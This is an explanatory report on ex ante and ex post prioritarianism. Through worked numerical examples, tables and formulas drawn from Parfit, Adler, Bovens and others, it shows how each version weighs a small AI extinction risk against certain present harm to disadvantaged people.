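# Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism: weighing AI extinction risk against present AI harms to disadvantaged people

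## What is priority to the worse off, and why does risk divide its defenders?

Prioritarianism is the ethical view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. Early discussions mostly dealt with cases in which everyone knows what each choice will bring about. When outcomes are uncertain, prioritarians disagree about who should get the extra weight. Ex ante ("beforehand") prioritarians give it to people whose prospects are poor, while ex post ("afterwards") prioritarians give it to people who end up badly off. This disagreement bears on how to weigh the risk of human extinction from AI against the harm AI does now to disadvantaged people.

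Some critics argue that worry about AI causing human extinction draws attention away from the people AI harms now. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argued that a fixation on hypothetical superintelligence makes people forget the damage already under way. Among other examples, Marcetic cited a US strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls after, by Marcetic's account, military staff trusted an AI targeting tool to catch errors in their intelligence. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that constant talk of the end of the world makes matters worse. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch takes a milder position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It accepts that long-term risks are serious but puts its own effort into present and near-future problems.

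The usual reply is to calculate the expected number of lives saved. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) relayed an argument from Jacob Tsimerman, who left mathematical research for AI safety after winning a Fields Medal, that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation. The two sides disagree partly about the facts. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction by AI within a decade above 10 per cent, and Ball rejects the framing behind such figures. Even if the two sides agreed on a probability, they would still have to decide how a small chance of death for everybody compares with severe harm to people whose lives are already going badly. A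 count of expected lives leaves out how well off anyone is.

### The Priority View

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the view its name and standard wording in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He started from a case of Thomas Nagel's. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap, and can move either to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. In Parfit's version, the healthy child's well-being is 20 in the city and the other's is 10; in the suburb, they are 25 and 9.

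Utilitarians favour the option with the greater total well-being, so they choose the suburb, by 34 to 30. They often favour helping the badly off, but only because such people tend to be easier to help. In Nagel's case the handicapped child is harder to help, since the city gives that child one unit more than the suburb would, and the other child five fewer. A prioritarian may still think the one unit matters more. That depends on how much priority the worse off should get, which Parfit left to judgement.

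Priority to the worse off is different from the familiar point that a hundred dollars usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, which already gives a utilitarian reason to give the money to the poor person. Parfit's units measure benefit itself rather than money, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse-off person's gain even though the two gains are equal. In Parfit's phrase, "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance". This claim has no exceptions, because it concerns the weight of a benefit rather than its size, whereas the point about money is a generalisation from experience and fails when, for example, a better-off person would get more out of some resource.

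Egalitarians also favour the worse off, but they do so because they think it bad that some people have less than others. Prioritarians think that helping a badly off person matters just as much if nobody else is doing better. Parfit compared this to the thin air on a mountain, where people high up would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. For prioritarians, harm to a poor family therefore has the same weight whether or not somebody else is growing rich from AI.

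Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree most clearly when a loss to the better off helps no one. If a disaster blinded every sighted person, an egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself would have to admit that it made the world better in one respect, because it closed the gap between the sighted and the blind. A prioritarian would not think the disaster made the world better in any respect.

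### The priority function

Philosophers and economists calculate with prioritarianism by applying a priority function, g, to each person's well-being, w, and adding up the results. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2025) says that g must rise with well-being, have no jumps, and rise more slowly at higher levels, so that each further unit of well-being adds less than the one before. Here w measures how well a person's whole life goes.

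Suppose g(w) = √w. A person whose well-being goes from 9 to 16 then moves from 3 to 4 on the moral scale, and a person who goes from 16 to 25 moves from 4 to 5. The two improvements count equally, although the first is a gain of seven units and the second a gain of nine. With any function that rises more and more slowly, as the square root does, taking well-being from a better-off person and giving the same amount to a worse-off one raises the total on the moral scale, provided the gap between them narrows. Adler regards this as one of the main reasons to prefer prioritarianism to utilitarianism, which is indifferent to such a transfer.

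A prioritarian's verdict can depend on how sharply g flattens, as the case of Nagel's two children shows (Parfit supplied the levels; the calculation is an added illustration). With square roots, the suburb scores 5 + 3 = 8 and the city about 7.6, so a square-root prioritarian agrees with the utilitarian in choosing the suburb. With g(w) = −1/w, which flattens much faster, the city scores −0.150 and the suburb −0.151, so the city, the better option for the handicapped child, wins narrowly. Adler notes that as g bends more sharply, the view approaches leximin, a rule under which no gain to the better off, however large, can outweigh a loss to the worst off. The square root is well towards the utilitarian end of this range, so a verdict that holds for it may fail for a function that gives the worst off more priority.

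The square root also needs a meaningful zero. It counts the step from 9 to 16 the same as the step from 16 to 25. If we add 100 to everybody's level, no one's gains or losses change, but the step from 109 to 116 counts for less than the step from 116 to 125. So a prioritarian who uses this function has to say what a life at zero is like, which a utilitarian comparing outcomes for a fixed group of people doesn't need to do.

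### Where the function goes when outcomes are uncertain

Parfit's lecture assumes that we know how well off everyone would be under each choice. David McCarthy points out in *The Priority View* that early work on prioritarianism mostly followed Parfit in leaving out risk. But a real policy has many possible outcomes, and telling us to favour the worse off does not settle whether "worse off" refers to what people can expect or to what they end up with.

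The choice is easier to see in a table. Luc Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, sets out a risky policy with one row for each person and one column for each way things might go, and gives each column a probability. Each row shows one person's prospect, and each column shows a complete outcome for everybody. The figures below are Adler's, for a policy with two equally likely outcomes and two people, Ava and Barry.

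| | Outcome 1 (probability ½) | Outcome 2 (probability ½) | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | 25 | 81 | 53 |
| Barry | 81 | 25 | 53 |
| Sum of square roots | 14 | 14 | |

Ex ante prioritarians start with the rows. Ava's expected well-being, the average of her possible levels weighted by their probabilities, is 53, and so is Barry's. They take the square root of each expectation, about 7.28, and add the two to get 14.56. Ex post prioritarians start with the columns. In the first outcome, the square roots are 5 and 9, which add up to 14. The second outcome has the same total, so the policy scores 14.

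A safe policy that gives both people 50 for certain scores 14.14 on either method. An ex ante prioritarian therefore prefers the risky policy and an ex post prioritarian prefers the safe one, even though they agree on the facts, the probabilities and the priority function. Under the risky policy, the rows show that Ava and Barry each expect 53, so neither is badly placed. But the columns show that one of them is certain to end up at 25, although we don't know which.

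In general form, let p(s) stand for the probability of outcome s, let wᵢ(s) stand for the well-being of person i in that outcome, and read Σ as "add up". Then:

Ex post value = Σₛ p(s) × ( Σᵢ g(wᵢ(s)) )

Ex ante value = Σᵢ g( Σₛ p(s) × wᵢ(s) )

The ex post method applies g to every person's well-being in every outcome, adds up the results across people, and takes the expected value of those sums. The ex ante method finds each person's expected well-being, applies g to it, and adds up the results across people. Johan Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, says the methods differ only in when they apply g. Without g, the order of the steps doesn't matter. A utilitarian gets 106 for Ava and Barry whether they first add across people or first find each person's expected well-being, so utilitarians who go by expected well-being don't have this disagreement.

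The split appears even with one person. Imagine someone who has an even chance of a life at 0 or a life at 100. The expected level is 50, so the ex ante value is √50, or about 7.1. The ex post value is the average of √0 and √100, which is 5. Since a certain life at 25 also scores 5, an ex post prioritarian with this function would swap the gamble for a certain life at 26. An ex ante prioritarian would swap it only for a certain life above 50.

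Because g flattens, losses below the average weigh more than equal gains above it, so a prospect never scores higher ex post than ex ante. The two scores are equal when each person's level is certain. The prioritarian's reason for the lower ex post score is that a life at 0 is very bad and sparing someone from it carries extra weight, rather than caution on the person's behalf.

Ex post prioritarians, like ex ante prioritarians, evaluate a choice before its outcome is known, which is why Bovens calls the term "ex post" "somewhat ill chosen." Suppose an official must decide whether to regulate raw milk, which might cause an outbreak of disease. An ex post prioritarian would assess how good or bad each possible result would be for the whole population, then weight those assessments by the probability of each result. An ex ante prioritarian with the same evidence would instead assess what each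 consumer can expect.

Both the example and the formulas assume that a prospect with a higher expected level of well-being is better for the person who faces it. McCarthy observes that recent writers tend to ensure this by basing the well-being scale on judgements about gambles, whereas early writers compared the sizes of benefits directly. The two scales may differ, in which case a ranking of policies could be utilitarian on one and prioritarian on the other. Adler explicitly adopts and defends the assumption. Without it, the first step of the ex ante method could misstate how good a gamble is for Ava, before any priority is given to the worse off.

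Wlodek Rabinowicz examined prioritarianism under risk in work from 2001 and 2002 that McCarthy calls groundbreaking. Gustafsson cites McCarthy's 2006 and 2008 papers for the formulas of both the ex ante and ex post versions, although McCarthy has since concluded that the priority view is false. Adler defends the ex post version and uses it to assess government regulation of deadly risks.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey defended a third method in 2010. It replaces each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of those levels. With square roots, three people at 9, 25 and 100 are as good as three people at 36. Ava and Barry's risky policy has an equivalent of 49 in either outcome, so Fleurbaey's method ranks 50 for each above it, as ex post prioritarianism does. For the single person with an even chance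 of 0 or 100, it ranks the gamble equal to a certain 50, as ex ante prioritarianism does.

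## How does each version weigh a small extinction risk against certain harm to the worst off?

Suppose a government can either remove a small risk that everyone will die or spare a few badly off people a harm they would otherwise certainly suffer. Ex ante prioritarians are more willing than ex post prioritarians to spare the few. Both versions put the same value on preventing the certain harm, so they disagree only about the value of removing the risk.

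### What a lower risk of death is worth

Regulators usually value safety in money. They ask how much a person would pay for a small cut in the risk of dying, then divide the amount by the size of the cut. Richer people can pay more, so their safety counts as more valuable. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, compared this method with utilitarianism and the two versions of prioritarianism. For each view, they calculated the social value of risk reduction, which is the good done per unit of reduction in one person's risk of death.

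Suppose a person survives with probability p and then has well-being u, and otherwise has well-being v. The 2012 paper used a single-period model, in which v was the value of leaving money to one's heirs. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to whole lives. There u is the lifetime well-being a person can expect if they survive the present period, and v is the lifetime well-being they have already had if they die now. Death therefore doesn't set anyone's lifetime well-being to zero, since a person who dies at sixty has still had sixty years of life.

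If we treat u as a single known level, the value of reducing the person's risk is:

Utilitarian: u − v

Ex post prioritarian: g(u) − g(v)

Ex ante prioritarian: g′(expected well-being) × (u − v)

Utilitarians score the person's prospect as pu + (1 − p)v. If p rises by one percentage point, they have one more chance in a hundred of u and one fewer of v, so the score rises by a hundredth of u − v. Ex post prioritarians score the prospect as p × g(u) + (1 − p) × g(v), so the same change raises their score by a hundredth of g(u) − g(v), the difference between the moral score of the longer life and that of the life cut short.

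Ex ante prioritarians score a person's prospect as g(pu + (1 − p)v). A higher chance of survival raises the person's expected well-being at the rate u − v, as it does for a utilitarian. Ex ante prioritarians multiply this rate by g′, the slope of the priority function at the person's expected level of well-being. Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, call this slope a "priority factor". Because g is steeper at lower levels, the factor is larger for people with lower expected well-being.

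Suppose someone faces a 1% risk of death and will have a lifetime level of 100 if they survive and 25 if they die now. The utilitarian value is 75. With g(w) = √w, the ex post value is 10 − 5 = 5. The ex ante value is 75 times the slope of the square root at 99.25, or about 3.76. The ex post and ex ante values are on the same moral scale, so we can compare them with each other but not with the utilitarian value.

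Neither the utilitarian nor the ex post formula contains p. Adler and his co-authors proved that on these two views the value of a given cut in risk doesn't depend on how much risk the person already faces, whereas on the ex ante view it grows with that risk. For the person in the example, the ex post value is 5 at every level of risk. The ex ante value is 3.75 when the risk is close to zero, 5 when it is about 58%, and 7.5 when death is almost certain.

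Removing a whole risk can be treated as a series of small cuts. If a person is certain to fall from 100 to 25, the cuts take the risk from 100% to zero. Ex ante prioritarians value the first cuts at 7.5 per unit of risk and the last at 3.75. The average over the full range is exactly 5, which is also the ex post value, so the two versions agree about a certain harm. If the risk starts at only 1%, all the cuts come from the low-value end of the range, so ex ante prioritarians value removing it at less than the ex post rate of 5 per unit of risk.

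For every priority function g, removing an extinction risk r between 0 and 1 is worth less ex ante than ex post. Let u be a person's wellbeing if extinction does not happen and v their wellbeing if it does. Removing the risk is worth r × (g(u) − g(v)) ex post and g(u) − g((1 − r)u + rv) ex ante. The ex ante value is smaller because a gamble scores higher ex ante than ex post, so there is less to gain from removing it.

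### A choice that affects 1,000 people

The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 people, 900 have a lifetime well-being of 100 and the other 100, who are disadvantaged, have 25. There is a 1% chance that AI kills all 1,000, which would reduce lifetime well-being to 25 for the 900 and 4 for the disadvantaged. AI will also certainly harm 20 of the disadvantaged, lowering their well-being from 25 to 9. The government can remove the risk or prevent the harm, but not both.

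| | Remove the risk | Prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 92,180 | 91,804 |
| Ex post, square root | 9,460 | 9,452 |
| Ex ante, square root | 9,460 | 9,464.1 |

If the government removes the risk, everybody's level is certain, so the two versions give the same score. The 900 contribute 10 each, the 80 unharmed disadvantaged people contribute 5 each, and the 20 victims contribute 3 each, for a total of 9,460.

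If it prevents the harm instead, the 1% risk remains. Ex post prioritarians score each possible outcome separately, which gives 9,500 without a catastrophe and 4,700 with one. Weighting these by 99% and 1% gives 9,452. Ex ante prioritarians start from each person's expected well-being, which is 99.25 for the 900 and 24.79 for the disadvantaged. The square roots are about 9.9624 and 4.9790, and the total is 9,464.1. Both versions add up scores person by person, so the totals would be the same if each of the 1,000 people faced a separate 1% risk.

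Utilitarians and ex post prioritarians therefore remove the risk, and ex ante prioritarians protect the 20.

The verdicts depend on the number of victims. If the government could prevent both the harm and the risk, the prioritarian total would be 9,500. Ex post prioritarians count the risk as a loss of 48 from that total and each victim's harm as a loss of 2, so they are indifferent between preventing the harm and preventing the risk when there are 24 victims. Ex ante prioritarians count the risk as a loss of 35.9, so their break-even number is about 18. For utilitarians, the risk is a loss of 696 units of expected well-being and each victim's harm is a loss of 16, so their break-even number is 43.5.

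The two versions disagree about 20 victims because 20 lies between their thresholds of 18 and 24. With 15 victims, all three views favour removing the risk. With 30, both kinds of prioritarian would protect the victims and only utilitarians would remove the risk. With 50, everyone would protect the victims. In this example, whether we give priority to the worse off at all makes more difference than whether we do so ex ante or ex post.

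In a world of eight billion people with the same proportions, the threshold is about 144 million victims for ex ante prioritarianism, 192 million for ex post prioritarianism and 348 million for utilitarianism. Each victim would lose nearly two-thirds of their already low lifetime well-being. So even under ex ante prioritarianism, at least if it uses the square root, present harm must be on a very large scale to outweigh a 1% risk of the catastrophe described here.

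### How strong is the priority?

The square root belongs to a family of priority functions called Atkinson functions, which have the form g(w) = w^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ). A larger γ (gamma) gives more priority to the worse off. With γ = ½, the function is twice the square root, so it ranks options the same way as the square root. With γ = 1 it becomes the logarithm, and with γ = 2 it is −1/w.

Adler illustrates these numbers by asking how much money can be lost in a transfer before it stops being worthwhile. Suppose we take a small sum from someone on a middle American income, about $41,000, and give it to someone on about $22,000, but some of it is lost along the way. Even a utilitarian would approve if at least 53 cents of each dollar arrived, since money does more for the poorer person. Prioritarians accept larger losses. The table below compares Adler's figures with the break-even numbers for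 the 1,000-person example.

| Strength of priority (γ) | Cents per dollar that must arrive | Break-even number, ex post | Break-even number, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 53 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| ½ (square root) | 48 | 24 | 18 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 44 | 14 | 7.5 |
| 2 (−1/w) | 37 | 6.75 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 21 | 26 | 0.06 |

As γ rises from 0 to 2, both versions give more weight to the present victims, and the gap between them widens. The ex post number is about a third higher than the ex ante number with the square root, and nearly five times as high with −1/w. An ex ante prioritarian who uses −1/w would rather spare two disadvantaged people than remove a 1% risk of death from all 1,000, even though the risk lowers expected well-being more than twenty times as much as the harm to those two people does.

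At γ = 5, however, the ex post number is back up to 26, higher than with the square root. A function that flattens so sharply puts nearly all its weight on the lowest levels, and the catastrophe would leave the disadvantaged at 4, the lowest level in the example, while the present victims are at 9. So on the ex post version, whether very strong priority favours present victims depends on how low we place the people a catastrophe would kill. On the ex ante version, a 1% chance of 4 only lowers a disadvantaged person's expectation from 25 to 24.79, while the present victims can expect 9. At γ = 5, ex ante prioritarians would therefore spare a single victim rather than remove the risk from everyone.

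Giving stronger priority to the worse off also changes whose safety matters most. In the example, a catastrophe would take 75 units from each of the 900 better-off people and 21 from each disadvantaged person. With the square root, ex post prioritarians still give more weight to saving a better-off person than a disadvantaged one, by 5 to 3, but with −1/w they give seven times as much weight to saving the disadvantaged person.

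Hammitt and Treich report the same reversal in a simulation based on American incomes and death rates. Utilitarians would value a given cut in the risk of death 2.5 to 3 times as much for a person in the richest fifth as for a person of the same age in the poorest fifth, because the richer person would lose a longer and better life. With γ = 1, prioritarians of both kinds would value the cut about equally for the two people at young ages, and up to 1.5 times as much for the richer person at older ages. With γ = 2, they would value it only 0.5 to 0.7 times as much for the richer person as for the poorer one.

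In that simulation, the strength of priority affected the results more than the choice between ex ante and ex post did. The choice can still matter in practice, because the simulation compared small cuts in the risks that different people ordinarily face in a year. The two versions diverge when a small risk to many people is weighed against a certain loss to a few, which the simulation did not test.

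### How large is the risk?

The gap between the two versions also depends on the size of the risk the government removes. Again using the square root, for a person who would fall from 100 to 25, the ex post value of removing a 1% risk is 1.33 times the ex ante value. The ratio is 1.19 for a 50% risk and 1 for a certain loss.

Below 1%, the ratio of the ex post value to the ex ante value hardly changes. Ex post prioritarians who use the square root value removing the risk to this person at no more than four-thirds of the ex ante figure, however small the risk. The ratio could not exceed 2 even if the person would fall to zero. With −1/w, the limit is the person's well-being without the catastrophe divided by their well-being after it. This is 4 for the person who would fall from 100 to 25 and 6.25 for a disadvantaged person who would fall from 25 to 4. The versions therefore differ most when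 a catastrophe would leave people with only a small fraction of the well-being they would otherwise have had.

If the number of victims stays at 20, utilitarians favour removing the extinction risk once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 0.46%. With the square root, the threshold is 0.83% for ex post prioritarians and 1.1% for ex ante prioritarians. These differences are small compared with disagreements about the facts. Anyone who accepted Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would remove the risk on all three views.

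With −1/w, the choice of version matters much more. Ex post prioritarians would remove the risk if it were above about 3%, while ex ante prioritarians would protect the 20 until the risk reached nearly 13%. An ex post and an ex ante prioritarian who agreed that the risk was 10%, and on how much priority the worse off should get, would therefore still reach opposite conclusions.

All these figures assume that the government can remove the risk completely. Real policies are more likely to reduce it a little, like the 0.1% cut in Jacob Tsimerman's argument. How much an ex ante prioritarian values a small cut depends on how much risk there is already. For the person at 100, with the square root, the ex ante value per unit of risk removed is 3.75 when the background risk is close to zero, 3.90 at 10% and 4.74 at 50%. The ex post value is 5 in each case. Above a background risk of 58%, the ex ante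 prioritarian values the cut more than the ex post prioritarian does.

Ex ante prioritarians are not necessarily keener than ex post prioritarians to prevent extinction, even when it is very likely. A high background risk leads them to give more weight to preventing extinction, but it also lowers the expected well-being of the people AI is harming now, so they give more weight to each unit of expected well-being that those people lose. Which effect is larger depends on the figures.

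### Starting low and losing for certain

The 20 victims in the example start at a lower level than most of the people at risk, which matters to both kinds of prioritarian. Their loss is also certain and falls on only a few people, which matters only to ex ante prioritarians. The amount each person would lose differs too. The table separates these differences by setting every loss at 16 units and keeping the expected number of losses at 20. It gives the value of preventing those losses, using the square root for both versions of prioritarianism.

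| Who faces the loss | Utilitarian | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people at 25, for certain | 320 | 40 | 40 |
| 2,000 people at 25, with a 1% risk each | 320 | 40 | 32.1 |
| 20 people at 100, for certain | 320 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2,000 people at 100, with a 1% risk each | 320 | 16.7 | 16.0 |

Utilitarians value preventing all four losses equally. Both kinds of prioritarian give a certain loss 2.4 times as much weight when the victims start at 25 rather than 100. Only ex ante prioritarians care whether the loss falls on 20 people for certain or is spread over 2,000 people as a small risk. For them, spreading the loss among people at 25 lowers the value of preventing it by a fifth.

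Among people at 100, spreading the loss out makes a difference of only about 4%. Concentration matters most when the loss is large relative to a person's starting level. Sixteen units is nearly two-thirds of the well-being of a person at 25 but less than a sixth of the well-being of a person at 100, and the square root curve is nearly straight between 84 and 100. A risk of death is different because death can take most of a lifetime's well-being even from someone well off. When a person at 100 would fall to 25, spreading the loss out as a 1% risk lowers the ex ante value of preventing it by about a quarter.

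Adler, Hammitt and Treich describe the effect of concentration as a preference for "risk equity". Suppose a policy moves some risk of death from a person at high risk to a person at low risk, without reversing which of them faces the higher risk. The expected number of deaths stays the same. If the two are equally wealthy, ex ante prioritarians consider the policy an improvement, whereas utilitarians and ex post prioritarians are indifferent to it. If they are not equally wealthy, ex ante prioritarians may favor or oppose the policy, since it might move risk from a rich person to a poor one.

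The same feature leads ex ante prioritarians to favour identified victims, by which Adler and colleagues mean people who have little or no chance of surviving without help. The paper also connects it with environmental justice, since people who live with several hazards at once already face a higher risk, so ex ante prioritarians put more value on making them safer. Disadvantaged people may well be in that position. But the argument would not give extra weight to an AI harm that was certain to strike somebody if each person had only a small chance of being the victim.

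Some philosophers think this preference for identified victims counts against the ex ante approach. Tomi Francis objects that an ex ante form of partial aggregation gives "an implausible degree of priority to preventing identified over statistical harms". Partial aggregation is the view that many serious harms can together outweigh a graver one but trivial harms never can. Ex ante prioritarians have no such rule about trivial harms, and the extra weight they give to concentrated losses can be calculated. It can be modest with the square root, as the table shows, but it is much larger with −1/w, which gives the objection more force.

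In the 1,000-person example, the catastrophe would also kill the disadvantaged, who would lose 21 units each. With the square root, ex post prioritarians give each of those units a weight of about 0.143, compared with 0.125 for each unit that the 20 victims of the present harm would lose, because the catastrophe would leave people worse off, at 4 rather than 9. Ex ante prioritarians also give the present victims' units a weight of 0.125, but they give only about 0.100 to each unit of expected well-being that the risk takes from a disadvantaged person, because someone with a 99% chance of staying at 25 has much better prospects than someone who is certain to fall to 9.

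## Does it matter that in an extinction everyone dies together?

People often seem more alarmed by deaths that happen together than by deaths that happen one at a time. Hammitt and Treich suggest that this may be why many resist nuclear power, which could cause a disaster, but accept coal, whose fumes routinely kill people. Extinction would be the extreme case, since everyone alive would die in the same event. Neither version of prioritarianism gives any weight to whether people die together, because both add up scores person by person.

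### One certain death or a small chance of everyone's

Hammitt and Treich illustrate this with N people who are all equally well off. In one case, there is a 1/N chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone survives. In the other, exactly one person dies, chosen at random. Both kinds of prioritarian, like utilitarians, are indifferent between the two cases.

Let u again be a person's lifetime well-being if they survive, and v if they die now. In the first case, the ex post prioritarian score is N × g(v) with probability 1/N and N × g(u) otherwise, so its expected value is g(v) + (N − 1) × g(u). In the second case, exactly one person dies in every possible outcome, so the score is always g(v) + (N − 1) × g(u). Ex ante prioritarians also rank the cases equally, because each person has a 1/N chance of dying in both and therefore the same expected well-being.

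For eight billion equally well-off people, a one in eight billion chance of extinction would therefore be as bad as the certain death of one person picked at random. A 1% chance would be as bad as the certain deaths of 80 million. Tsimerman's argument, which equates a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of extinction with eight million lives, relies on the same equivalence. Prioritarians of both kinds can accept it if the eight million are a random sample of humanity, but ex ante prioritarians would reject it if the eight million were identified victims.

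The general condition, which Adler calls Decomposability, is that two policies are equally good if they give each person the same lottery over lifetime well-being, regardless of how different people's outcomes are correlated. Adler states it for utilitarianism and ex post prioritarianism. Ex ante prioritarianism also meets the condition, because it ranks policies using only each person's expected well-being.

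Adding up person by person can still account for how one person's death affects others. In Adler's example, Darsh is healthier while his friend or relative Mario is alive. An analyst assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of outcomes for the two men, then works out Darsh's own lottery from them. Darsh is worse off in outcomes where Mario has died, and this lowers the prioritarian total. The same procedure works if Mario's survival is itself part of Darsh's well-being, rather than only a cause of his good health.

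Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, recall Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of which has a hidden defect. Each person has a one in four chance of dying whether they fly together or separately, but if they fly separately, one of them will die and three will grieve. Suppose, to add some numbers, that a survivor's well-being is 100 if the family is intact and 64 if bereaved, and that anyone who dies is at 25. With square roots, flying together scores 35 ex post and about 36.1 ex ante, while flying separately scores 29 ex post and about 29.5 ex ante. Both kinds of prioritarian would put the family on one plane, because grief lowers the survivors' well-being.

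An extinction would leave nobody to grieve, so once we count grief, each death in an extinction is slightly less bad than an isolated death would be. A catastrophe that killed most people but not all would be different. Its survivors might lose their food supply and their institutions along with their families, and both versions would count those losses. Neither would add anything further for the number who died at once. (Whether to count the people who would never be born is a separate question.)

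### Four ways to distribute one risk

Bovens constructed four prospects that separate these features. Three people eat a raw food that might be contaminated. Each has a well-being of 1 if healthy and 0 if the food kills them, and there are three equally likely outcomes. With correlated risk, an outbreak kills all three in one outcome and nobody in the other two. With anti-correlated risk, a different person dies in each outcome. With focused risk, the same person dies in every outcome. The fourth prospect is regulation, which would make the food safe but lower everyone's well-being by a third of a unit, leaving each at 2/3 for certain.

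The table lists each person's level in the three outcomes. The levels are from Bovens, and the scores were calculated for this report using the square root.

| | Correlated | Anti-correlated | Focused | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ |
| Person 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ |
| Person 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ |
| Ex post score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.45 |
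| Ex ante score | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2 | 2.45 |

Total expected well-being is 2 in all four cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. An ex ante prioritarian ranks focused risk worst and the other three equal. An ex post prioritarian ranks regulation best and the other three equal. Neither prioritarian distinguishes correlated from anti-correlated risk, although only correlated risk includes a chance that everybody dies.

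We can also use the scores to work out how much each kind of prioritarian would give up for safety. Three people at 4/9 for certain would score 2, the same as the ex post score for each of the three risks, so an ex post prioritarian would accept a regulation that took up to 5/9 of a unit from each person to remove any one of them. An ex ante prioritarian would accept the same loss to remove the focused risk, but at most 1/3 of a unit each, the expected loss, to remove a risk that everyone shares equally. So only the ex post prioritarian would accept more than the expected loss to prevent the outbreak. They would do so because of how badly off anyone who died would be, not because the victims would die together, since they would give up just as much to remove the anti-correlated risk.

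Extinction resembles the correlated risk, and an AI harm that is certain to fall on people we can already identify resembles the focused risk. Bovens's three people start out equally well off, so the ex ante prioritarian's special concern about the focused risk cannot arise because the victim was already disadvantaged.

Bovens offers a "Distribution View" rather than a defence of either version of prioritarianism. It starts from four things a policy analyst might dislike: inequality within an outcome, the chance of a catastrophe, inequality between people's expectations, and each person's own exposure to risk. Bovens says that Parfit's Priority View also favours the badly off, "but not on distributional grounds." A prioritarian minds that the person who dies is at 0, whereas Bovens's analyst may mind that this person is at 0 while the others are at 1.

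An analyst who dislikes only unequal outcomes ranks correlated risk equal to regulation and above the other two risks. An analyst who wants only to avoid catastrophe ranks correlated risk last of the four. One who dislikes only unequal expectations gives the same ranking as the ex ante prioritarian. One who is concerned only about individual exposure to risk ranks focused risk equal to regulation, because nobody is in doubt about their fate. Bovens says that preferring focused to anti-correlated risk for that reason may seem inhumane in a case about food safety. He thinks it more reasonable when the people at higher risk have chosen it, as base-jumpers have. That justification would not apply to most people whom AI harms without their consent.

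The ex post prioritarian's ranking results from giving equal strength to two of Bovens's concerns, unequal outcomes and catastrophe. If an analyst applies the square root both to inequality within each outcome and to differences between outcomes, correlated, anti-correlated and focused risk all have a value of 4/9, and regulation has a value of 2/3. The analyst's dislike of unequal outcomes favours correlated risk, the dislike of catastrophe counts against it, and the two cancel exactly. Bovens sees no reason why they should always cancel. He suggests that we may care most about avoiding catastrophe when the worst outcome is death, but most about inequality when it is ruinous medical bills.

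### Do equal risks make mass death more likely?

An ex ante prioritarian wants two equally well-off people to face equal risks of death. In 1980, Ralph Keeney proved that this preference conflicts with avoiding mass death when risks are independent, meaning that one person's death doesn't change anyone else's chance of dying.

Hammitt and Treich illustrate the result with two ways of distributing one expected death. Either each of N people has an independent 1/N chance of dying, or two people have a 1/2 chance each and everyone else is safe. The first is more equal, but anywhere from 0 to N people could die, whereas at most two could die in the second. With 1,000 people, there is about an 8% chance that three or more die under the more equal distribution.

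The reason lies in the variance, a measure of how widely the number of deaths can spread around its average. If person i dies with probability pᵢ, independently of everyone else, the variance is:

Variance = Σᵢ pᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ²

The first sum is the expected number of deaths, which stays the same when we move risk from one person to another. The second gets smaller as the risks become more equal, so the variance rises. The variance is 0.5 when two people each have a 1/2 chance of dying, and 0.999 when 1,000 people each have a 1/1,000 chance. Ex ante prioritarians therefore favour the arrangement with the higher variance, but only because it is fairer to individuals, not because they prefer mass death.

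Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, which limits how directly his result bears on extinction. If 1,000 people each face an independent 1/1,000 risk of death, the chance that all of them die is 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. Extinction is a real possibility only because a common cause could kill everyone. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) makes this criticism and extends the analysis to risks that depend on one another.

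Bovens's prospects show that the conflict can disappear. Suppose we start with the focused risk and want to give all three people an equal chance of death. If we draw lots to decide who will die, we get the anti-correlated risk, and exactly one person still dies. If we instead expose everyone to the same outbreak, there is a one in three chance that all three die. An ex ante prioritarian considers the two changes equally good.

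In practice, we may not know how risks depend on one another. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a planner who must protect three buildings from an earthquake but has only enough resources to secure two fully. If the planner secures two, exactly one building will collapse. If the planner spreads the resources evenly, each building has a two in three chance of surviving, but the planner can't say how many will collapse without knowing whether they tend to fall together. The paper proves that in Keeney's model, making risks more equal always increases this kind of uncertainty about the total loss.

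This uncertainty doesn't affect either kind of prioritarian, because both can assess the even distribution knowing only that each building has a one in three chance of collapse. This is a practical advantage in assessing AI risk, because someone who estimates each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe doesn't also have to estimate how often such catastrophes would kill everyone rather than half of humanity, as long as their estimate of each survivor's well-being accounts for how many others have died.

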